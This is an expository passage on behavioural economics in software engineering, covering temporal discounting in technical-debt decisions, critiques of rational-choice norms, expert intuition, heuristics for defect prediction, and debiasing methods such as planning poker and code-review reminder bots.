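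The size of the stakes matters most for software. If Yechiam is right, developers should show little loss aversion when a bad tool wastes an hour or two of their time. Loss aversion is more likely in decisions that could ruin a product or a career, but none of the experiments with developers involved stakes that high.

### Two ways of discounting the future

The other complication in most technical decisions is time. The standard economic model values an amount *A* that arrives after a delay of *D* years at

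A × e^(−rD)

with a constant discount rate *r*. One justification for the formula is that the benefit might never arrive. If a company drops one module in five each year, a module's chance of lasting *D* years is 0.8^D, which is the same as e^(−0.22D). A developer who doesn't mind waiting should therefore still discount savings in that module by 22% a year. Short lives are common in software. Derek Jones, in Shape of Code's *Payback time-frame for research in software engineering* (2021), argues that because most source code does not last long, research on software development should aim to pay off within three to five years, not thirty.

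Experiments on people's choices usually fit a different formula better, called hyperbolic discounting:

A / (1 + kD)

This value falls quickly at first and then more slowly. In a 1981 experiment by the economist Richard Thaler, which *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* uses as an illustration, the median student would accept 30 dollars in three months, 60 dollars in a year or 100 dollars in three years in place of 15 dollars now. If people discounted at a constant rate, all three answers would imply the same annual rate, but they imply 277%, 139% and 63%. The hyperbolic formula fits the answers better, though not exactly, with *k* values of 4, 3 and 1.9.

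The hyperbolic formula can also produce the changes of plan that a constant rate rules out. With *k* at 0.5 a month, saving 4 days now is better than saving 5 days next month, which is worth only 5/1.5 = 3.3 days now. If both savings are a year further off, the 5 days are better, at 5/7.5 = 0.67 against 4/7 = 0.57.

### A feature now or a library for later

Christoph Becker and colleagues brought these methods to software in *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*. They questioned 33 employees of two large Greek companies. Each participant imagined managing a project that was ahead of schedule, with a spare week. They could spend five person-days either building a feature planned for the next iteration or integrating a library. The library had a 60% chance of saving some effort over the rest of the project and a 40% chance of saving none. Participants wrote down the smallest saving that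 would make them choose the library, first for a one-year project and then for projects of up to ten years.

A participant who cared only about the average outcome would need 5/0.6 = 8.3 days to break even. Answers ranged from 1 to 80 days. A high answer need not mean impatience, since prospect theory predicts high answers from the risk alone. Under the theory's 1992 parameter estimates, someone who sees the five days as a possible loss would ask for about 15 days.

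To isolate the effect of time, the researchers compared each person's answers for longer projects (*F*) with their answer for one year (*P*). The discount rate is ln(F/P)/t, where *t* is the difference in years. The median rate was about 70% a year for the two-year project and roughly 40% for the five-year one, and the curves for the two companies were almost identical. These rates are far above the 5% or 10% used in financial models of technical debt. At 40%, if a clean-up takes 10 days and saves 3 days a year for four years, the savings are worth about 5 days at the time of the clean-up.

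In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, Fabian Fagerholm and colleagues repeated the questionnaire and collected 129 responses, including 13 from students, in 16 groups from six countries. Answers ranged from 1 to 700 days, and the median discount rate was again positive and declined with the length of the project. They found no link between discounting and age, years of work, training or how agile the team was.

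Much of this may simply reflect developers wanting the library to save a fixed number of days for every year of the project. A developer who wants 10 days a year will answer 10 days for one year, 20 for two, 50 for five and 100 for ten. The researchers' formula turns these answers into discount rates of 69% for two years and 40% for five, which are the median rates in the Greek companies. The replication sums up each person's discounting as an area under a curve, which is 9 for someone whose answer never changes and falls towards 0 with steeper discounting. The developer who wants 10 days a year scores 2.43, which is also the median score in Germany and the score of the participant whose curve the replication prints as an example.

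At least one of the Greek participants reasoned in this way, writing that the library must repay the effort "at least over every year". This could be a rule of thumb for investments or an allowance for the work of keeping a library up to date. It could also be real impatience, because the hyperbolic formula with *k* = 1 and the delay counted from the one-year project gives the same answers. The questionnaire can't separate these explanations, because a longer project both delays the savings and gives the library more years to produce them. Keeping the project at ten years and varying only when the savings arrive would remove the problem.

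*Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* notes that several participants seem to have answered in savings per year rather than total savings. Someone who wrote "10" every time on that basis wanted ten times as much from the ten-year project, but the analysis records no discounting. Derek Jones, who reanalysed the Greek data for Shape of Code in 2019, found that several participants asked for less as the project got longer and others never varied their answers. He could fit one hyperbolic curve to the larger company's answers but not to the smaller one's.

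The same doubt applies to the replication's most striking result, that people with experience in more areas of development discounted less. The median score was 2.46 for those with narrow experience, 4.26 for the middle group and 9 for those with broad experience. A score of 9 means that the typical broadly experienced developer gave much the same answer for one year and for ten. These developers may take a longer view, or they may have read the question differently. The statistical evidence is not strong either. The p-value was 0.02, but the replication tested five background factors, and chance alone would produce a result like this for at least one of them about 10% of the time.

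### Impatience or a fair allowance

The questionnaire stated the 60% chance so that participants would not add their own discount for uncertainty. The researchers also multiplied every answer by 0.6, which *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt* describes as factoring the risk out. This multiplication does not affect the discount rate, because the 0.6 appears in both *F* and *P* and cancels. The study separates risk from delay only if participants believed the chance was 60% for every project, however long.

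Some participants did not take the 60% as given. One wrote that the risk is easier to take "for bigger timeframes". This would make a long project look safer, and the measured discount rate would then understate impatience. Others considered further reasons the savings might not materialise, although the 60% was meant to cover all of them. If a participant also sees a 20% chance each year that the company cancels the project, that risk accounts for 22 percentage points of the measured discount rate. If the measured rate is 40%, impatience accounts for only the other 18 points.

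The risk of cancellation can also explain why the discount rate falls over longer periods. Suppose half of all projects face a 5% chance of cancellation each year, the other half face a 50% chance, and nobody can tell them apart at the start. A project then has a 72.5% chance of surviving one year and a 30% chance of surviving ten. A perfectly patient manager should therefore discount at 32% a year over one year but at only 12% a year over ten.

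Unlike the hyperbolic developer choosing between 4 days and 5, this manager changes plans only for a reason. A project that has survived for a year is more likely to be one of the safe ones, so waiting becomes more attractive, as the manager expected. Both studies asked each person only once, so they cannot tell a bias from an allowance for cancellation. To do that, researchers would have to return to the same people a year later and see whether they had changed their minds without learning anything new.

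They would also have missed the kind of impatience most likely to cause technical debt. Economists often model it with the formula

β × δ^D × A

for anything that is not immediate. A β of 0.7 takes 30% off the value of every later benefit, whether it comes next month or in ten years, and δ is an ordinary yearly discount. A developer with this β may put off a clean-up every week while sincerely planning to do it the next. In the questionnaire, nearly all the library's savings come later whatever the length of the project, so β cancels out just as the 60% does. If δ is 1, this procrastinator looks perfectly patient.

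It matters less that nobody received real savings. *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compared real and imaginary rewards in the laboratory, in the field and online. People discounted both alike, although the researchers had expected payment to matter most for choices involving same-day rewards. The rewards were for the participants themselves, however, whereas the days a library saves mostly benefit a company.

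This difference matters when people change jobs. In *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, Fagerholm and colleagues list staff turnover, incentives and project cycles among the good reasons for discounting, and add that their scenario has no optimal answer. If a developer has a 15% chance of leaving each year, it is sensible for the developer to discount the benefits by an extra 16% a year, because they may not be there to enjoy them. The company loses out, because the next person on the team would save the same days. A manager who wants more long-term work from this developer has a conflict of interest to resolve, and teaching the developer about discount rates would not resolve it.

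## When a departure from the rational norm is not a mistake

A developer who discounts future savings at 40% a year may be impatient, or may be allowing for the chance that the project will be cancelled. Anyone who calls that rate a bias assumes that the economic model is right and the developer is wrong. Christoph Becker, who ran the first of the discounting studies with his colleagues, argues in *Beware the Normative Fallacy* that software engineering researchers make this assumption too readily. In his view, they confuse theories of how people should choose with theories of how they actually choose.

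### Becker's argument

Becker traces expected utility theory to the analysis of games of chance, and quotes Kahneman and Tversky's remark that it modelled an idealised decision maker rather than real people. The software methods that score options against weighted criteria descend from this theory. Becker argues that the theory does not describe how people actually decide, but that researchers still use it as a description when they write interview questions and interpret the answers. He concludes that their studies report reasoning that engineers never did, and that advice based on these studies can treat sound judgement as a defect.

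He has three objections to rational-choice theories as descriptions of behaviour. Their assumptions are false, since people do not have fixed and transitive preferences or judge each option independently of the others. Their predictions fail. And much of the research on these theories uses short written scenarios without context, which show how people behave in a laboratory but not at work.

The objection to the assumptions is sound, and Allais's lottery tickets show that real choices break at least one of them. Becker adds that the assumptions are hard to adjust because they are the theory's axioms, but theorists have adjusted them. Prospect theory, for example, drops the independence axiom.

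As part of his objection to the predictions, he charges that Kahneman and Tversky saved expected utility theory by tuning its parameters and kept its normative assumptions. Prospect theory does reduce to expected utility if the weights equal the probabilities and the reference point never moves. But "tuning" is a little unfair, because no setting of expected utility's parameters predicts that people will choose differently when a question is reworded.

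The charge is fairer if it concerns the standard for judging people's choices. Altman (2021), in *Methodological challenges in Behavioural Economics*, also observes that Kahneman and Tversky's approach keeps the economists' norms as its benchmark and counts departures from them as errors. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, go further and ask whether the field is conventional economics in disguise, since models such as prospect theory are almost surely wrong about people's mental processes. Graziotin, however, cites Kahneman as an ally against purely rational models. Becker and Graziotin can both be right, because Kahneman rejected the rational agent as a description of how people choose but kept it as the standard for judging their choices.

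The objection that laboratory effects may not occur in real work applies to most experiments on developers' choices under risk, which used imaginary projects. Research on estimation gives it some support, since irrelevant information had much smaller effects on companies that researchers paid for real bids. But anchoring also occurs in courtrooms and property sales, so a laboratory effect may well appear elsewhere.

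Becker's evidence that the fallacy is common in software engineering is thin. It comes from his group's two literature reviews, which found nine and 13 studies of actual decisions, so the "many studies" number at most 22. One of the 13 was by Zannier and Maurer, who explicitly looked for other ways of deciding.

### One critical bug or all twenty

To illustrate the fallacy, Becker imagines a team with 20 related bugs in a new system, one critical and 19 severe. The team values fixing the critical bug as much as fixing four severe ones. One strategy has a 90% chance of fixing the critical bug, and the other has a 33% chance of fixing all 20. If the critical bug counts as 1 and each severe bug as a quarter, fixing everything is worth 1 + 19/4 = 5.75. The first strategy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the second 0.33 × 5.75 ≈ 1.9.

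Many people would still fix the critical bug, and Becker writes that this is strictly speaking an error according to the normative model. But the choice violates only the rule of maximising expected value. With a square-root utility function, the first strategy has an expected utility of 0.9 × √1 = 0.90 and the second 0.33 × √5.75 = 0.79, so a rational agent with these preferences would fix the critical bug. This agent would want at least a 37.5% chance of fixing everything before switching. Becker also objects that expected value is a poor guide to a single gamble. That is a good reason to use expected utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies for both single and repeated choices.

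Becker thinks people would give sensible reasons from outside the gamble. Fixing the critical bug is easier to explain to stakeholders, reduces the team's stress and may help with the other bugs. A rational agent can take all of these into account. If fixing the critical bug gives the team even a 25% chance of fixing the other 19 afterwards, that strategy is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.25 × 4.75) = 1.97. This is more than the 1.9 for the alternative, so even a risk-neutral agent would choose it.

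The team may also have time for both strategies. If the two attempts are independent, it has a 93% chance of fixing the critical bug and a 33% chance of fixing the rest. The order doesn't change the expected total of 2.5, so starting with the critical bug loses nothing and will usually end the emergency sooner.

These calculations justify the choice but do not explain it. A researcher who inferred from the square root that the team was averse to risk would be committing the normative fallacy, because the team may have dealt with the most alarming bug first. Becker's point about interviews therefore holds despite the mistake in his example. He recommends asking "How did you reason about this?" instead of how people computed the value of each option. In one published study, researchers asked engineers which factors they consider when deciding when to fix a defect, and how they weight them.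 An engineer who fixed a defect because an angry customer phoned can still name factors and weights, and the study will then report them even though they played no part in the decision.

An open question is better, though it may not be enough. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain their own decisions accurately. They describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first say how. Researchers then took the nurses through particular cases in detail and found the signs they were using. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

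The same kind of interview works for technical jobs. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) used it with people who work out what a program does without its source code. Participants went through notable past projects while the interviewer asked follow-up questions. A researcher studying defects could take the last three that an engineer fixed and ask what the engineer saw first, what they did next and what would have changed their mind.

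### Recognising what to do

Becker's preferred alternative to rational choice is naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work. It grew out of research in the 1980s on commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list their options. Klein and his colleagues expected the commanders to narrow their choice to two options and compare them, but the commanders usually thought of only one, and it was usually good enough.

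Klein explains this with the recognition-primed decision model. A commander recognises a fire as a typical example of some kind of fire, which brings to mind what to look out for, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and what people normally do. The commander then imagines carrying out the usual action and goes ahead if it would work. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it or, failing that, moves on to the next most plausible action. Expectations serve as a check, because a fire that does not behave as expected may be of a different kind.

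A developer might do the same when a website slows down at exactly nine, ten and eleven o'clock. The developer recognises the pattern and thinks that stored copies of the site's data probably all expire on the hour, so the database has to rebuild them at once. The developer expects the logs to show a burst of database queries at those times, and they do. The developer then imagines that spreading the expiry times at random would spread the load too, and chooses that fix. If the logs had shown no burst, the developer would have had to reconsider what kind of problem it was.

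Klein's account resembles Simon's satisficing, since in both the search ends with the first option that will do. Klein adds that experts tend to think of a good option first, because their ideas come from experience. Suppose an experienced developer's first design is right 80% of the time, and spending two more hours comparing alternatives would raise this to 95%. The comparison is worth making only if a wrong design would waste more than 2/0.15, or about 13 hours. A beginner whose first design is right 30% of the time, and who could reach 70% with the same two hours of comparison, should compare whenever a mistake would waste more than five hours.

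There is some evidence of recognition-primed decisions in software. Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, observed ten people at a multinational software company as they thought aloud during 34 code reviews. The reviewers first found out what the change was for, then went through it part by part. For each part, they worked out what the code did, judged it and decided what to do next, such as writing a comment, looking for more information or voting. The researchers built a model of this process from the questions reviewers asked, and noticed while building it how much it resembled Klein's.

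Code review is a weak test of Klein's theory, however, because the reviewer has to say whether a single proposed change is good enough and so has little opportunity to compare options. A stronger test would use a task such as choosing how to store a program's data, where experts could easily compare designs. The designers whom Zannier interviewed sometimes compared options, so recognition cannot explain every design decision.

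The field studies also leave open whether experts would do better if they compared more options. Becker writes that professionals who relied on recognition often outperformed rational methods in a fraction of the time. But Kahneman and Klein explain that this research usually identifies experts by their colleagues' opinion, which can show that one commander is better than another but not that either is as good as possible. Researchers who study only people with a record of success also won't find out how often the same way of deciding fails.

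### Simple rules that suit their surroundings

Klein's experts know a great deal, but Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can work well because it ignores information. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) treat the performance of such rules as a question for experiment, since the assumptions behind rational models often don't hold in an uncertain world. A heuristic is ecologically rational if it fits the environment in which people use it. In *Why Heuristics Work*, Gigerenzer separates the descriptive study of which heuristics people have from the prescriptive study of where each one succeeds or fails.

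Ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate, as Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier report, for instance when outcomes are hard to predict and there are few past cases. Suppose a team's back-end tasks take 12 hours on average and its front-end tasks 10, with a standard deviation of 8 hours for both. The team doesn't know this and has to estimate the averages from finished tasks. It can keep a separate average for each kind of task or use one average for everything:

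| Finished tasks of each kind | Typical error with separate averages | Typical error with one average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 32 | 1.4 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 100 | 0.8 hours | 1.1 hours |

The single average has a built-in error of an hour because it ignores a real difference between the two kinds of task. But it draws on twice as many tasks, so chance affects it less, and it gives better estimates until the team has finished about 32 tasks of each kind. Only after that would an observer be right to call it a bias when the team lumps all its tasks together.

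Jia, Zhang and Capretz (2016), in *The environmental factors influencing individual decision-making behavior in software projects*, bring ecological rationality into software engineering as the successor to bounded rationality. Their review of 40 studies identified 237 factors that influence individuals, with autonomy the most common. These factors show that surroundings matter, but an ecological argument also requires identifying a particular rule and giving evidence of where it works.

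### Four questions about a Java class

Tim Menzies's research group tested such a rule on defect prediction. A fast-and-frugal tree is a short series of questions in which at least one answer to each question settles the matter at once. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, had a program build trees from records of past defects. For Log4j, a Java tool that other programs use to keep logs, one tree asks these questions about each class, the basic unit of a Java program:

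1. Is it connected to four or fewer other classes? If so, predict no defect.
2. Can a message to it set off more than 32 methods? If so, predict a defect.
3. Does it keep any of its data private? If so, predict a defect.
4. Are its methods short on average? If so, predict a defect, and otherwise none.

Each of the four questions can end the classification with a verdict of either "defect" or "no defect", which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The program built a tree for each combination, kept the one that scored best on older versions of the software and tested it on the newest. The last two questions only pick up patterns among the classes that the earlier questions leave unclassified, so they are not a reason to make data public or methods longer.

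On ten Java systems, the trees did better than four standard prediction methods, with very few exceptions. One measure combined missed defects with false alarms, and the other was based on how many defects people would find by inspecting a fifth of the code. The trees also stayed accurate when they used only the quarter of the measurements that developers changed most often. In predicting how long GitHub issues would stay open, they beat all their rivals in 43 of 56 comparisons.

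The contest favoured the trees, because the program chose each tree with the same measure that later decided the winner. The rival methods did not have this advantage. The measure for missed defects and false alarms is

distance = √(((1 − share of defects found)² + (share of sound modules flagged)²) / 2)

where 0 is perfect. In the earlier example of 1,000 modules, the predictor that never flags anything is the more accurate one, but its distance is 0.71, against 0.19 for the one that finds 80 of the 100 defects. A method that aims for accuracy will therefore do badly here even if it learns as much from the data.

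The same group later gave a competing method this advantage. *How to "DODGE" Complex Software Analytics* (Agrawal, Fu and colleagues, 2019) tried 30 combinations of prediction methods and settings for each system and kept the one that scored best on past data. On average, it beat the trees by about 10% on one measure and 5% on the other, although the trees still won on two of the ten systems on the distance measure. So the simple trees did better than complex methods with default settings, but usually worse than complex methods with good settings.

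Agrawal and colleagues also suggest why the trees came so close. If scores on two measures between 0 and 1 vary by about 0.2 anyway, only 5 × 5 = 25 results are worth telling apart, and a few dozen attempts will reach most of them. This supports Gigerenzer, since simple rules lose little when outcomes are this noisy. It doesn't show that developers' own rules of thumb are any good, because a computer derived these trees from hundreds of past cases. The winning pattern of answers also varied between systems and measures, and the most common pattern won in only 14 of 40 cases. A developer who took a successful rule from one project to the next could easily have the wrong one.

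### When to trust a developer's intuition

Klein, known for studying successful experts, and Kahneman, known for studying errors, spent several years looking for the source of their disagreement and were surprised to agree on most questions. They hold that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing mostly meet these conditions. Picking stocks does not, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price. People's confidence in their judgements is a poor guide to whether they are right.

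Expertise also tends to be patchy, so someone can have excellent judgement in one part of a job and poor judgement in another. Kahneman and Klein do not discuss programming, but some parts of it meet their conditions for skilled intuition and others do not.

Debugging usually lets developers build reliable intuition. The same faults produce the same symptoms repeatedly, and a developer who changes a line can run the program and see within minutes whether the change worked. An experienced developer's hunch about an ordinary crash therefore deserves some trust, even if the developer can't explain it. Hunches about intermittent faults are less reliable because the feedback is misleading. If a test fails in three builds out of ten, a useless change has a 70% chance of passing the next build, and the developer may conclude that it worked. The chance that a useless change passes every build falls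 below 5% only after nine builds, so a developer who regularly stops after one will come to trust fixes that do nothing.

Estimating can be hard to learn even though every finished task shows how long the work took. That result may come weeks later, after the requirements have changed, and the estimate itself can affect the work. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for situations in which people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who could apparently sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them. A developer who stretches the work to fill the estimate will likewise take the result as proof of good judgement.

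Short tasks give better feedback. The developers in METR's 2025 trial judged the length of such tasks fairly well but misjudged the effect of AI tools, an example of the patchy expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe.

Software architecture, the large-scale structure of a system, offers the least opportunity to learn. An architect who makes one major choice every two years will have made only ten in twenty years, and may have left before some of the consequences appear. Companies don't build the same system twice to compare designs. Parts of the job are still learnable, because a load test can show in an afternoon whether a design copes with ten thousand users. An architect may therefore be much better at predicting how fast a system will be than how easy it will be to change in five years, yet feel equally sure of both predictions.

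Where cues are weak, formulas often do better than people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were better in 63 studies and worse in eight, with no difference in the other 65. This is partly because people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a simple formula fitted to each clinician's own judgements was nearly always more accurate than that clinician. The formula had no information that the clinician lacked, but it gave the same answer to the same case every time. Formulas might improve estimates of software effort in the same way, because these also depend on weak cues. But formulas need many similar cases and stable conditions, which rules them out for most decisions about architecture.

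### Standards that need no theory of choice

Becker writes that if researchers choose a false theory as their baseline, "we should locate error and bias firmly on their side". This goes too far, because a standard does not have to describe how people think. Arithmetic is a poor description of how shop assistants think, but a shop assistant who gives the wrong change has still made a mistake.

Kahneman and Klein give a similar example. A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. That is wrong whatever their goals are, because the bat would then cost 1.10 dollars and the total would be 1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half of the students at top American universities get this wrong, and up to 90% at somewhat less selective ones.

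Several findings about developers show errors that researchers can identify without assuming anything about what developers want, provided the developers were trying to predict the effort. When software professionals give ranges they call 90% certain, the actual effort falls outside them far more than one time in ten, so the ranges are wrong by the developers' own standard. Anchoring is almost as clearly an error, because two different average estimates for the same project cannot both be right.

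In the example of the 20 bugs, by contrast, no outcome could show that the team chose wrongly. If it fixes the critical bug and the other 19 cause trouble for months, the choice may still have been reasonable given the odds. The only test is whether the choice is consistent with the team's other choices, and a single choice almost always passes. Consistency becomes a useful standard when researchers compare several choices, as Graf-Vlachy did with his two descriptions of the same delay. Few developers would defend letting the wording determine their choice, so they could probably accept this standard themselves.

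Becker also depends on checkable outcomes. When he writes that experts outperform rational methods, he is comparing the results of the two, which he could not do if every standard were a researcher's prejudice.

### Calling every habit wise

Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, argues that behavioural economists tend to see biases where there are none. The studies that labelled almost half of developers' actions as biased probably have this fault. But it is just as easy to mistake a real error for rational behaviour, because an ingenious researcher can find a utility function that fits almost any single choice, or imagine an environment in which almost any habit would work well. A tester who never enters invalid data might be concentrating on the features most users need, or might be lazy, and the first explanation sounds equally plausible in both cases.

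Becker comes close to this error when he suggests that engineers who ignore new methods from researchers may often be exercising sound judgement based on long experience. Some surely are, but by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, their experience supports that judgement only if it includes the method or something like it. An engineer who tried a testing method on two projects and dropped it has evidence against it, while one who never tried it or anything like it is at most guessing, however many years they have worked.

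Claims that a habit suits its environment can be tested. Many teams respond to an outage by undoing the latest release before they know the cause. If this takes 5 minutes and a proper diagnosis takes 60, undoing the release first saves time on average when the release is to blame in more than one outage in 12. A team can check this by counting how many of its last 50 outages came from a new release. If two did, the habit wastes time, and if 30 did, it saves a great deal. The count does not settle every case. When a release has changed the format of the stored data, going back to the old program can damage that data and turn a short outage into a long one.

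## Training, nudges and incentives

A team may find from its outage records that undoing the latest release wastes time, but it still has to change what people do during an outage. Behavioural economists and psychologists have tried to change behaviour by training people, presenting choices differently and paying for different results. These remedies could also help a rational developer who has consistent preferences but is too busy to look everything up or remember every promise. A remedy's success therefore does not prove that it corrected a bias.

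The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described four levels of training against bias in 1981. The weakest warns people that they may be biased without saying how. The second tells them the direction of the error and perhaps its size, for example that software projects usually take 30% to 40% more effort than estimated. The third gives people feedback on their own record, such as "your last ten features took 13 days after estimates of 10". The strongest is a long programme of practice with feedback and coaching. If training fails, the alternative is to redesign the task so that the error does less harm.

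A rational developer would have little use for the general warning, because it doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower an estimate. The personal record is ordinary evidence that anyone who reasons well would use. In their review of cognitive biases, Mohanani and colleagues found little research on which of these steps work for software developers.

### A workshop on bias

In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen tested a workshop on cognitive bias. They asked 410 developers from 15 companies in seven countries how many lines of code per hour they had written on their last project. Before answering, some had to say whether the figure was below 200, and others whether it was above 1. Just before these questions, 118 had attended the two-to-three-hour workshop, which covered anchoring, overconfidence and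 other biases and included an exercise with some personal feedback.

To measure the effect of the workshop, the researchers left out three countries with unusually high or low estimates. That left 272 developers, 102 of whom had attended. These are the average estimates in lines per hour, without the highest and lowest fifth of the answers in each group:

| Number in the question | No workshop | Workshop |
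|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86 | 31 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 |

The gap between the estimates of developers who saw the high number and those who saw the low one was 21 lines with the workshop and 73 without it. Even with the workshop, the high-number group's estimates were three times as high. The 0.72 standard deviations reported in the abstract is the difference between estimates with and without the workshop, not what remained of the anchor's effect of 1.19. Estimates varied less with the workshop, so the remaining gap was still about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 without it.

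The researchers assigned the anchors at random but not the workshop. For example, none of the Romanian developers attended it and all the New Zealanders did. The workshop also covered optimism, so it may have made people more modest about their productivity as well as more resistant to anchors. Greater modesty would explain why the workshop did not raise the estimates of those who saw the low number. It is unlikely to explain the workshop's whole effect, because estimates in the low group were 22% lower among those who attended, and the same cut would have brought the high group down only to 67.

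Participants did the estimating task straight after a lesson on anchoring. Shepperd and colleagues did not test how long the effect lasts, and a client's casual remark six months later is harder to recognise as an anchor. Of the earlier studies they review on raising awareness of bias, one found a modest benefit, another found none, and a third found a reduction in overconfidence but not in anchoring.

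A rational but busy developer might also have given lower estimates after the workshop. Someone unsure of their productivity could take "less than 200" as a hint about the usual range, then ignore it after learning that researchers choose such numbers arbitrarily. Counting the lines in the project's records would be better than guessing, though. Another remedy, from psychology, is to ask people to think of reasons why the anchor might be wrong. This has reduced anchoring in some experiments without removing it.

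### Planning poker

Planning poker, which the programmer James Grenning described in 2002, changes how a team estimates instead of trying to change the people. Each team member privately picks a card with an estimate for a piece of work, and everyone reveals their cards at once so that the first estimate can't anchor the others. Those with the highest and lowest estimates explain their reasons, and the team repeats the process until the estimates are close.

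Planning poker does not protect estimates from the influence of a number everyone has already seen, such as a client's deadline, and from the second round onwards people know one another's estimates. It also can't remove an error that the whole team shares. Suppose each developer underestimates a task by 3 days on average, with a further random error of 4 days that varies between people. A single estimate is then typically off by √(3² + 4²) = 5 days. The average of five estimates is off by √(3² + 4²/5) = 3.5 days, and the average of twenty by 3.1. Adding estimators reduces the random error but not the shared 3-day error. The team could reduce the shared error by adjusting for past overruns, with or without planning poker.

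Group discussion could still help if it brings up work that individuals forgot. Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold and colleagues (2008) introduced planning poker for half of the tasks in a real project. The agreed estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than the average of the same people's individual estimates. But the estimates that single developers made for other tasks in the project were similarly accurate, so it isn't clear that the method was worth everyone's time.

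Viljan Mahnič and Tomaž Hovelja (2012) had 13 student teams use planning poker to estimate the same set of features. The students underestimated the effort, and discussion lowered their estimates further. A group of experts came closer to the actual effort with planning poker than by averaging their individual estimates. Discussion may help only if someone in the group knows what the others have overlooked.

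Private estimates would make sense even if developers were perfectly rational. If a senior developer says "5 days" first, a junior who privately thinks 10 may reasonably conclude that the senior knows better and say 6. The next person then hears two low numbers and gives them even more weight. Each has behaved sensibly, but the team never learns that the junior's own estimate was 10 days.

### Reminders about overdue code

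A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues review before the team adopts it. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) describes a system at Microsoft that sends reminders about overdue pull requests. The system uses features such as the day of the week and the author's past record to predict how long a request should take. Once that time has passed and nobody has worked on the request for 24 hours, it identifies who is holding the request up and names that person in a comment. It sends at most one reminder per request.

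The researchers tested the system for nine months on 147 code repositories. They randomly assigned 12,356 overdue pull requests to no reminder, a basic reminder based only on the predicted time, or the full system:

| | Pull requests | Average time until closed | Share with a positive response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197 hours | |
| Basic reminder | 4,117 | 113 hours | 44% |
| Full system | 4,383 | 78 hours | 73% |

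The full system cut the average time by 61%. Its predictions had a typical error of 32.6 hours, only slightly better than the 36.4 hours from assuming that every request takes the average time. Most of the gain came from sending any reminder at all, which cut the average by 85 hours. Reminding the right person at the right moment cut it by another 35 hours.

This would make sense for developers who are rational but busy. Of 200 pull requests the researchers examined that had been open for at least two weeks, 130 were waiting for the author, and 49 of those already had approval. An author who has simply forgotten to finish needs only a short message. Developers disliked the basic reminders mostly when they already knew the information, for example that a request was late because of someone else. But colleagues can also see the comment, so it may work through embarrassment as well as memory.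 Sending the reminder privately would separate the two effects.

The 61% probably overstates what a company gains. Suppose a reviewer has two overdue requests that each take a day to review. Without reminders, the reviewer picks one at random, so each is finished after 1.5 days on average. If a reminder moves one to the front, it is finished after 1 day and the other after 2. In a trial, reminders would appear to halve the time, although the average is still 1.5 days. Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that a reminder delays the developer's other work. Their comparison group shared repositories, and probably reviewers, with the requests that got reminders.

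They also did not check the quality of the reviews. Microsoft then extended the system to 8,000 repositories and sent 210,000 reminders in 2021. Developers closed 84% of these requests within a week, much as in the trial, but without a comparison group, it is unclear how many they would have closed anyway.

*Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports a trial on more than 30,000 engineers at Meta, which dealt better with the problem of shared reviewers by randomising groups of engineers instead of single changes. When a change had gone 24 hours without any action, a bot reminded the reviewers most likely to respond. Time in review fell by 6.8% (p = 0.049) and time to first response by 9.9%. The time reviewers spent looking at changes did not fall significantly, which is some evidence that they weren't approving changes unread.

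The 6.8% in Meta's trial is an average over all changes, most of which never needed a reminder, while the 61% in Microsoft's covers only overdue ones. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. According to Meta (2022), the median change waited a few hours and the slowest quarter took about a day or more, so slow changes probably account for at least half of all the waiting. If the bot affected only those, it cut their wait by no more than about 14%. Another likely reason is that Meta's measure leaves out time spent waiting for a change's author, which is where Microsoft's reminders could save the most time.

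Reminders also can't help much when there is too much to review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the average size of a change written by a person roughly doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. If a team can review 12 changes a day and the number arriving rises from 10 to 15, its backlog grows by three a day, whatever order people review them in. Meta responds by letting routine, low-risk changes through with little human involvement. One would suggest the same for rational reviewers who had too much work.

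### Recommendations from bots

Static analysis tools can find some bugs without running the code, but many developers don't use them. In *Sorry to Bother You*, Brown and Parnin built a bot that sent each of 52 open source Java projects a pull request to install one such tool, Error Prone, with a standard message explaining it. Developers accepted two of the pull requests, rejected ten and did not respond to the other 40 within the week of the study. One of the two projects that accepted later removed the tool because it caused problems.

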